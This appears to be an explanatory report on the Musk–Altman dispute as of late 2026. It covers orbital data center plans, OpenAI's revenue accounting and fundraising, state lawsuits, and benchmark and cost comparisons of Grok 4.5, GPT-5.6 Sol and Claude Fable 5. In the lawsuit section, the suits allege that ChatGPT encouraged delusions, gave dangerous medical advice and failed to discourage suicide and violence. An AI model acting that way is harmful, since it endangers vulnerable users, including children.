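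Kyber Galaxy, the computer Nvidia presented on December 1, will go into Starmind satellites and perhaps those of other companies, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). Jewett (2026) reported in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that the two companies developed it together by redesigning Nvidia's Vera Rubin system for space. The announcement makes a test flight more likely but gives little information about the cost of a large network.

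### Tests by other companies

The startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025. A month later it ran Google's Gemma language model in orbit and trained a language model there, both firsts, according to The Next Web. This showed that a modern commercial AI chip can work in space, at least for a while. But an H100 draws less than a kilowatt, and AI1 would have to supply about 200 times as much power and remove the heat it produces. Starcloud planned a 200-kilowatt satellite for October 2026, which would have been larger than AI1. It has also asked to operate 88,000 satellites.

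Google plans to launch two test satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027, in a project called Suncatcher with the satellite company Planet Labs. Eventually it wants to fly 81 satellites in a formation about a kilometer across. Google doesn't expect launch costs to fall below $200 per kilogram, or orbit to match the ground on energy costs, until the mid-2030s. Its analysis is a useful check on Musk because Google also wants orbital computing to succeed. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data center satellites, and a Chinese network of 12 satellites has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The number of companies trying suggests the idea is more than Musk's sales pitch, although most of them have so far tested very little hardware.

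### A first flight, a useful service and a share of AI computing

A first AI1 flight in late 2027 looks achievable. SpaceX has a design, a computer, permission for low orbits and a rocket that has put satellites into orbit twice. The rocket needn't be cheap or reusable for a single test. A delay into 2028 would not be surprising, since SpaceX had not flown an AI satellite by early December 2026. News reports often treat this first flight as the arrival of the whole technology. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, wrote in October that satellite-based computing may be here by 2027, though Starcloud had already done it on a small scale in 2025.

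A useful service is harder because customers would have to choose it over a data center on the ground. SpaceX could probably sell some computing in orbit before 2030, especially for processing data from other satellites or to customers willing to pay for speed. Putting a gigawatt of computing in orbit would take 100 to 400 Starship flights, which means decades at the present pace, or between eight months and three years at the 145 launches a year that regulators already allow. Musk's February forecast was more ambitious. He predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI by early 2029. In Forethought's model, that requires launches at around $100 per kilogram, and therefore routine reuse of an upper stage that SpaceX first recovered in November 2026. Forethought thinks orbit could match the ground on cost between about May 2029 and May 2031 if Starship stays on schedule. The early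 end of that range would roughly fit Musk's date.

Orbital data centers are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. Forethought reaches the same conclusion, taking a meaningful share to be roughly a tenth of new capacity, though it thinks orbit could take much or even most of the new construction during the 2030s. Bain & Company, another consultancy, expects orbital data centers to start scaling up in the early 2030s. Canales doubts that SpaceX will get beyond a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. At Davos, Musk predicted that within five years there would be more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth. Forethought cites forecasts of about 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030. Matching that would take 10,000 Starship flights even at SpaceX's target weight.

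In Forethought's slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts go into orbit in 2031, after roughly 1,095 launches. In its fast scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in 2027, SpaceX flies it more than 10,000 times in about a year, and up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030. Altman's February claim that orbital data centers wouldn't matter at scale this decade would be wrong only if something close to the fast scenario happened. Both scenarios assume that AI doesn't transform engineering and manufacturing. If it does, SpaceX might build rockets and satellites much faster, but Forethought notes that a rush for computing could lead companies to burn more gas and oil on the ground first.

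## What OpenAI has told its investors

SpaceX's promises to its shareholders are public in its S-1, but outsiders know what OpenAI has told its investors only through leaks. Musk didn't accuse Altman of cheating investors, despite the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's July report. The closest he had come was in January 2025, when he wrote that SoftBank lacked the money for Stargate. The best evidence for such an accusation appeared after the July posts, when OpenAI gave investors a revenue figure about 40 percent higher than its usual accounting would produce. The difference probably has an innocent explanation.

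### The confidential filing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had sent the SEC a draft S-1. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). It had not decided when to list its shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Investors valued the company at $852 billion at the time (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*).

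Until OpenAI publishes the draft, outsiders can't see the audited accounts, the risk factors, the main terms of large contracts or the company's dealings with its own executives. Those dealings matter in Altman's case because the House Oversight Committee has asked about his personal investments. A company must normally publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors, so people who buy in an IPO can see this information first, but people who invest privately before then depend on what OpenAI chooses to show them.

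Anthropic also filed confidentially, then made its S-1 public on October 26 and listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI had not published its S-1 by early December. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* notes that Anthropic's results come from regulatory documents, while OpenAI's come from journalists' sources.

In August, finance chief Sarah Friar, who had earlier hinted at a listing in late 2026 or 2027, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast. She said the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that the markets weren't the reason. In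 November, Brockman said he expected OpenAI to be ready to go public in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

OpenAI now plans to go public in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* describes this as a delay, which it is for anyone who expected a listing in 2026. But the plan only narrows the timing Friar gave employees in August.

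### Revenue and losses

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost triple that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Growth had been slower before then. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits the recovery to demand for newer models and products for businesses.

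The losses grew too. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) relays the figures in the table, which The Wall Street Journal took from investor documents. The loss and the profit margin together imply the second-quarter revenue.

| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | About $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 |
| Third quarter | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

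The adjusted loss excludes the shares OpenAI gives employees as pay, which cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter. With them, the loss was $13.5 billion, the figure the Financial Times reported, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million. The Journal concluded that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

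### The $70 billion figure

In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion, based on information the company had given investors. Annualized revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by 12. In October, the Financial Times reported that documents for OpenAI's backers put the figure close to $50 billion at the end of September. That was about $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe", according to *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* in Hürriyet Daily News.

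The two figures differ in how they count sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, which keeps part of the money. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) says both methods comply with American accounting rules. OpenAI had calculated the higher figure using Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

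The $50 billion figure fits OpenAI's results for the quarter. It implies sales of about $4.2 billion in September. OpenAI says its annualized revenue grew more than 70 percent during the quarter, so June's sales were probably around $2.4 billion. If sales rose steadily from June to September, they would total roughly $10 billion for the quarter.

The choice of method greatly affected how expensive OpenAI looked. In September it sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion from investors, which is 20 times $70 billion but 28 times $50 billion. Someone who mistook the $70 billion figure for OpenAI's ordinary revenue would have thought the shares much cheaper than they were.

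Whether OpenAI misled anyone therefore depends on how it labeled the $70 billion, and the documents that would show this aren't public. Investors who had asked for a figure comparable to Anthropic's presumably understood what the number measured. OpenAI's backers also had the lower figure by early October, about three weeks before the October 30 deadline for committing money, so an investor who committed at the deadline would struggle to show that the earlier number had deceived him.

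Landymore (2026) is much harsher in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writing that the October figure was "$20 billion short of what it told investors" a month before. The figures do differ by that amount, but Landymore omits the accounting difference, which makes it sound as if $20 billion in sales had never existed.

### Forecasts and results

OpenAI has forecast its near-term revenue fairly well. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the company expected $12.7 billion that year, and CNBC later reported actual revenue of $13.1 billion. OpenAI now estimates $35 billion for 2026. It took in about $16.7 billion in the second and third quarters combined. If the first quarter was slightly weaker than the second, OpenAI needs about $12 billion in the fourth to reach that estimate. Three more months at September's level would bring in $12.5 billion.

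For 2027, OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion in revenue. This is a much bolder forecast, because it requires an average of $8.75 billion a month, more than twice September's revenue. The Information reported that OpenAI could use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Together, the revenue and cash figures suggest that OpenAI's spending will rise from about $80 billion to about $145 billion in one year. If it spent that much and its revenue only doubled, it would use up $75 billion in cash in 2027 instead of $40 billion.

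Most of the spending is for computing. In November 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Brad Gerstner, an investor in the company, had recently asked him on a podcast how a business with $13 billion in revenue could afford that. "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer," Altman replied. CNBC reported that by February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing costs through 2030. The two totals cover different periods, so a cut in planned spending can't explain the whole difference. The smaller total averages $120 billion a year, more than three times OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026.

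Its fundraising has fallen well short of its plans:

| | September 2026 plan | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sought | $30 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Valuation | At least $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Money received | None yet | About $11 billion by November 6 |

*OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell in late October. OpenAI then extended the deadline. This is bad news for the company, but it isn't evidence of deception. Investors who doubted the forecasts could refuse to invest, and some evidently did.

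The $122 billion in committed capital that OpenAI announced in March included $50 billion from Amazon, which agreed to pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion only when certain conditions were met. This gives some support to Musk's old complaint about Stargate, that OpenAI announces money before anyone has secured it.

### The case against OpenAI's promises

OpenAI arguably keeps choosing measures that flatter it. Annualized revenue multiplies the latest month's revenue by 12, which for a fast-growing business is more than it took in over the past year. The $70 billion figure included money that partners kept, and the adjusted loss leaves out billions of dollars in stock pay. Taken alone, these numbers make OpenAI look larger and closer to profit than it is. Private technology companies commonly use such measures, and Mills notes that Anthropic also left out stock pay when it reportedly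 told investors it had made an operating profit in the second quarter.

OpenAI says its business is growing quickly. It told the Financial Times that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. According to 金融界, Brockman said that business customers now provide more than half of revenue. Losses are also growing more slowly than sales. These are good reasons to think OpenAI has a real and improving business, but they don't show that it can triple its revenue in 2027. It has already promised to buy computing on the assumption that revenue will keep growing rapidly.

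Landymore adds that OpenAI increased its revenue by breaking a promise. Altman had called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort", and OpenAI introduced it in February 2026. But advertising accounts for little of the increase. It was bringing in about $1 billion a year by August, or $250 million a quarter, while quarterly revenue rose by more than $3 billion. ChatGPT's users have a grievance about this, but investors gain from the ads.

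At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is valued at about 95 times its 2025 revenue, close to the 94 times that buyers paid in SpaceX's IPO. But OpenAI is forecasting more sales of what it already sells, whereas SpaceX had never sold any computing in orbit. That makes Altman's forecast easier to believe, though OpenAI would be in more immediate trouble if its forecast were wrong.

### Complaints about investors

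In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors, and was examining Altman's internal communications. The inquiry followed the board's statement in November 2023 that Altman had not been consistently candid. It is the closest thing to official support for the idea that Altman deceived investors, but it doesn't establish that he did, and no charge is known to have resulted. A few weeks after the Journal's report, the WilmerHale review found that the board had not dismissed Altman over statements to investors.

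The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators. They didn't allege that the company had lied to investors. If they were right, though, the SEC may have heard less from employees than it should have.

No lawsuit by an OpenAI investor over the company's revenue figures or forecasts had attracted wide attention by early December 2026. Investors have little reason to sue yet, because those who bought in March at a valuation of $852 billion would find it hard to prove a loss if others are now buying at $1.25 trillion.

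They would also have to prove reliance directly, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on a public market. But OpenAI couldn't use the statutory safe harbor to defend its prediction of $105 billion, because it doesn't yet file public reports.

Altman had mocked Musk for selling to "public market investors", but OpenAI also plans to seek money from wealthy people and the firms that manage family fortunes, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Unlike SpaceX's buyers, any who buy before OpenAI's IPO will have no published S-1 to read and no claim under Section 11.

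### The attorneys general's suits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. In the October complaints, they allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

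These are serious accusations of deception, but the alleged victims are ChatGPT users and their families, not investors. Many state consumer laws let an attorney general win by showing that a company's claims were likely to mislead ordinary customers, even if nobody meant to deceive them. All nine states could therefore win without showing that OpenAI misled any investor.

The same evidence could still matter in both kinds of case. If OpenAI's internal files showed that it knew about dangers it was publicly denying, an investor who had relied on those denials might have a claim. OpenAI's S-1 will also have to describe any of these suits that could seriously affect the business. If that description is misleading, people who buy shares in the IPO can sue under Section 11.

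## How Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared

Altman also wrote that weekend that "a lot of benchmarks" suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was "the best model in the world right now" (Quartz, 2026). A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. Sol did lead many of them that week, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led others, including one of the broadest. Musk's Grok 4.5 trailed both on most tests and cost much less to use.

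### The two releases

| | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| General release | July 8, 2026 | July 9, 2026, after a limited preview from June 26 |
| Main purpose | Coding, office work and long tasks with many steps | The same, plus science and cybersecurity |
| Price per million tokens | $2 for input, $6 for output | $5 for input, $30 for output |
| Who could use it at first | Developers and users of Cursor and Grok Build, outside the European Union | Developers and paying ChatGPT subscribers |

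Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes. The Washington Examiner's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.5 on same day OpenAI rolls out new model* dates both releases to July 8, but the OpenAI model it refers to may be GPT-Live, a voice model that OpenAI introduced that day.

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 jointly with Cursor, an AI code editor company that SpaceX was then buying. Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus had been Anthropic's top family of models until Fable 5 came out in June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that SpaceXAI didn't claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models, so Musk was promising less than Altman. GitHub began offering Grok 4.5 in its coding assistant on July 28 (GitHub, 2026), although it belongs to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

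Sol is the largest of three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI also sells the mid-sized Terra and the small, cheap Luna, and it gave free users access to Terra in its coding and office tools.

### The government's request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners", at the US government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company told the government who was taking part. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says the government approved the participants, which would have given officials a veto over OpenAI's customers.

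Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported that officials were concerned about hacking. OpenAI called Sol its most capable model for cybersecurity. When OpenAI tested Sol on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because earlier in June the government had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline three days after its release, according to The Creators AI's *Fable 5 Shutdown, SpaceX Buys Cursor, OpenAI Recruits McKinsey*. But OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from customers, including people who defend computer systems. The preview lasted 13 days. Smillie (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials.

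Because of the preview, few outsiders had used Sol when it went on general sale, and many of the most enthusiastic early reviews came from OpenAI employees. Altman's claim therefore depended heavily on benchmark scores.

### The scores

The Gemini column gives the highest score that OpenAI's launch table lists for a Google model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Test | Source of the scores | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini |
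|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (broad mix of tasks) | Outside tester | 54 | 59 | 60 | 50 |
| Coding Agent Index | Outside tester | 76 | 80 | 77 | 43 |
| GDPval-AA (office work, rating) | Outside tester | 1,543 | 1,748 | 1,760 | 1,349 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (long programming tasks) | Outside tester for Grok and Fable; OpenAI for Sol and Gemini | 53% | 73% | 70% | 12% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | SpaceXAI for Grok and Fable; OpenAI for Sol and Gemini | 83% | 89% | 84% | 71% |
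| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | SpaceXAI for Grok; OpenAI for the others | 64.7% | 64.6% | 80% | 54% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | OpenAI | No score | 53% | 41% | 32% |

Artificial Analysis, an outside company that compares AI models, ran the tests in the first three rows. Its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) discloses that it worked with OpenAI on evaluating Sol before the release. That doesn't seem to have helped Sol much, since Artificial Analysis still ranked Fable 5 first on its main index.

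GDPval-AA turns head-to-head comparisons into scores using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5's 12-point lead over Sol means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 52 percent of the time. They would prefer Sol's work to Grok 4.5's about 75 percent of the time.

Some of Grok 4.5's strength in coding probably comes from Grok Build, the software SpaceXAI runs it in. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) reports two sets of DeepSWE results. In the first, each model ran in its own maker's software, and Grok 4.5 solved 62 percent of the tasks, against 66 percent for Fable 5. In the second, every model ran in the same simple software on a newer version of the test. Fable 5's score rose to 70 percent, and Grok 4.5's fell to 53 percent.

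Cursor left its own benchmark out of the comparison because an earlier copy of its code had accidentally gone into Grok 4.5's training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says this gave the model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor could have published a flattering score without mentioning the problem, so the disclosure makes its other figures somewhat easier to trust.

SWE-Bench Pro is the worst result in the table for Altman, because Sol only tied with Grok 4.5 and scored 15 points below Fable 5. *GPT-5.6* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimates about 30 percent of the test's tasks are broken. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI has an interest in discounting a test on which Sol did badly. Fable 5 passed 80 percent of all the tasks, so if the estimate is right, some of the broken tasks can still be passed.

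### The cost of a completed coding task

Price per token is a poor guide to what customers pay, because one model may use several times as many tokens as another for the same work. Artificial Analysis measured the full cost per task on its Coding Agent Index, and its *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) gives $2.49 for Grok 4.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. Sol cost about 40 percent less than Fable 5, or about $7.10.

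Those figures include failed attempts. Treating the index score as the percentage of tasks completed, which is only roughly right because the index combines three tests, the cost of each completed task is the cost per attempt divided by that percentage:

| Model | Cost per attempt | Tasks completed per 100 | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $2.49 | 76 | $3.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7.10 | 80 | About $8.90 |
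| Claude Fable 5 | $11.80 | 77 | $15.32 |

A customer with 100 tasks would pay about $249 for Grok 4.5 and $710 for Sol. The extra $461 buys four more completed tasks, at about $115 each. Sol is worth that if a failure would take a programmer two hours to fix, but not if someone can run the task again.

At launch, OpenAI said that Sol cost about a third less than Fable 5 on the same index. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) said that Sol cost less than half as much. Grok 4.5 is clearly cheaper than Sol by the first figure, and also by the second unless Sol's saving was very large.

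The cost gap was similar on the broader Intelligence Index, where Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task, Sol $1.04 and Fable 5 $2.75, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

### Whether Sol was the best in the world

Altman wrote that many benchmarks "suggest" Sol was the best, and Sol did lead many of them. It led the Coding Agent Index and two of its three tests, and tied with Grok 4.5 for first on the third. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) also reports the highest scores for Sol on finding information on the web and operating a computer. Two days after the main exchange, the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), which collects public leaderboards, ranked Sol first of 17 models on DeepSWE and first of 20 on Agents' Last Exam.

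But Altman left out the tests that Sol lost. Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index by one point and GDPval-AA by a very small margin. Its lead was much clearer on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, where it met 56 percent of the graders' criteria and Sol met 42 percent. In OpenAI's own table, Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, beat Sol at exploiting software flaws, 78 percent to 73.5 percent.

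People who had used both models were also divided. A reviewer at Every, a technology publication, called GPT-5.6 "our favorite model to collaborate with" but still gave Fable the jobs she wanted to hand off completely, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*. Willison, a programmer with early access, wasn't persuaded that Sol was better than Fable 5 at complex coding. The technology analyst Evans (2026) judged the two "roughly at par", which fits the scores best. Sol wasn't the best model overall, but it was the best for some work, especially coding on a smaller budget than Fable 5 required.

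Grok 4.5's main strength was its price, but it also led a few tests when it came out. It scored 33 percent on a simulation of customer service at a bank, against 31 percent for OpenAI's previous model. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reported that it scored 51.4 percent on a test of automating business software, against 48.6 percent for Fable 5. Neither comparison included Sol. Osmani quoted a user who called Grok 4.5 "not the best at anything, and not the cheapest either". That is fair on price, since Luna cost only $0.21 per task on the Intelligence Index, but too harsh on performance, given the tests Grok 4.5 led.

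Grok 4.5 was also more likely than Grok 4.3 to give a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know, a weakness that matters for office work. Artificial Analysis measured this hallucination rate at 54 percent, up from 25 percent for Grok 4.3, although the new model also got more questions right.

### Whether Musk accused OpenAI of misleading customers

Altman brought GPT-5.6 into the quarrel. None of Musk's posts in the exchange mentions the model or the people who pay for it, and Musk did not accuse OpenAI of misleading customers about it. 鲍 nevertheless read the "whole new level" post as an attack on how OpenAI treats its customers.

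The mistake is understandable, since both companies had released models that week and 鲍's article goes on to compare them.

### The dispute over Cursor

The two companies' competition over coding soon affected their customers. On June 16, four days after its shares began trading, SpaceX used its option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. The purchase closed on August 14, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026).

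Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI, which had supplied it for nearly four years. OpenAI's July 9 launch announcement quoted Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, calling GPT-5.6 one of the strongest models Cursor had tested. On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract on November 12 and would not give Cursor any new models before then. November 12 was 90 days after the purchase closed, which suggests that the contract set a 90-day limit.

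OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would obey OpenAI's terms of service. It says Musk's companies had violated earlier agreements. Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk admitted under oath this year that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI may have had another concern that it didn't mention. Cursor contributed trillions of tokens to Grok 4.5's training data, including records of how programmers worked with AI agents. Some Cursor customers used OpenAI's models, so those records could have included OpenAI's output. Cursor hasn't said whether they did. If SpaceX kept collecting records with that output, OpenAI would be helping to train a direct competitor.

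Cursor's chief executive played down losing OpenAI's models, saying they accounted for only about 5 percent of user traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Musk called Altman and Brockman completely untrustworthy and accused them of theft, Lenta.ru's *Маск обвинил руководство OpenAI в мошенничестве и краже* (2026) reported.

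OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthens Codex and makes access to models a means of competing. IDC adds that programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor if they buy access directly from OpenAI. This is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's stated concern, because its output would still appear in software that SpaceX owns, though OpenAI would have an agreement with each programmer. In 2025, Anthropic similarly cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI was expected to buy it.

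### The models that replaced them

Sol's lead over Grok on the Intelligence Index lasted about five weeks. On August 12, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave the new Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with Sol. Sol's score had risen two points since July, apparently because Artificial Analysis had revised the index. SpaceXAI kept the price at $2 and $6 per million tokens. Anthropic still held the top two places, with Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62.

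OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol in September, and a week later with GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol scored five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and cost $0.72 per task instead of $1.99, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI charged $2 and $10 per million tokens for it, nearly matching Grok 4.5's price within three months. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and the larger GPT-6.2 Astra, and again took second place on the index.
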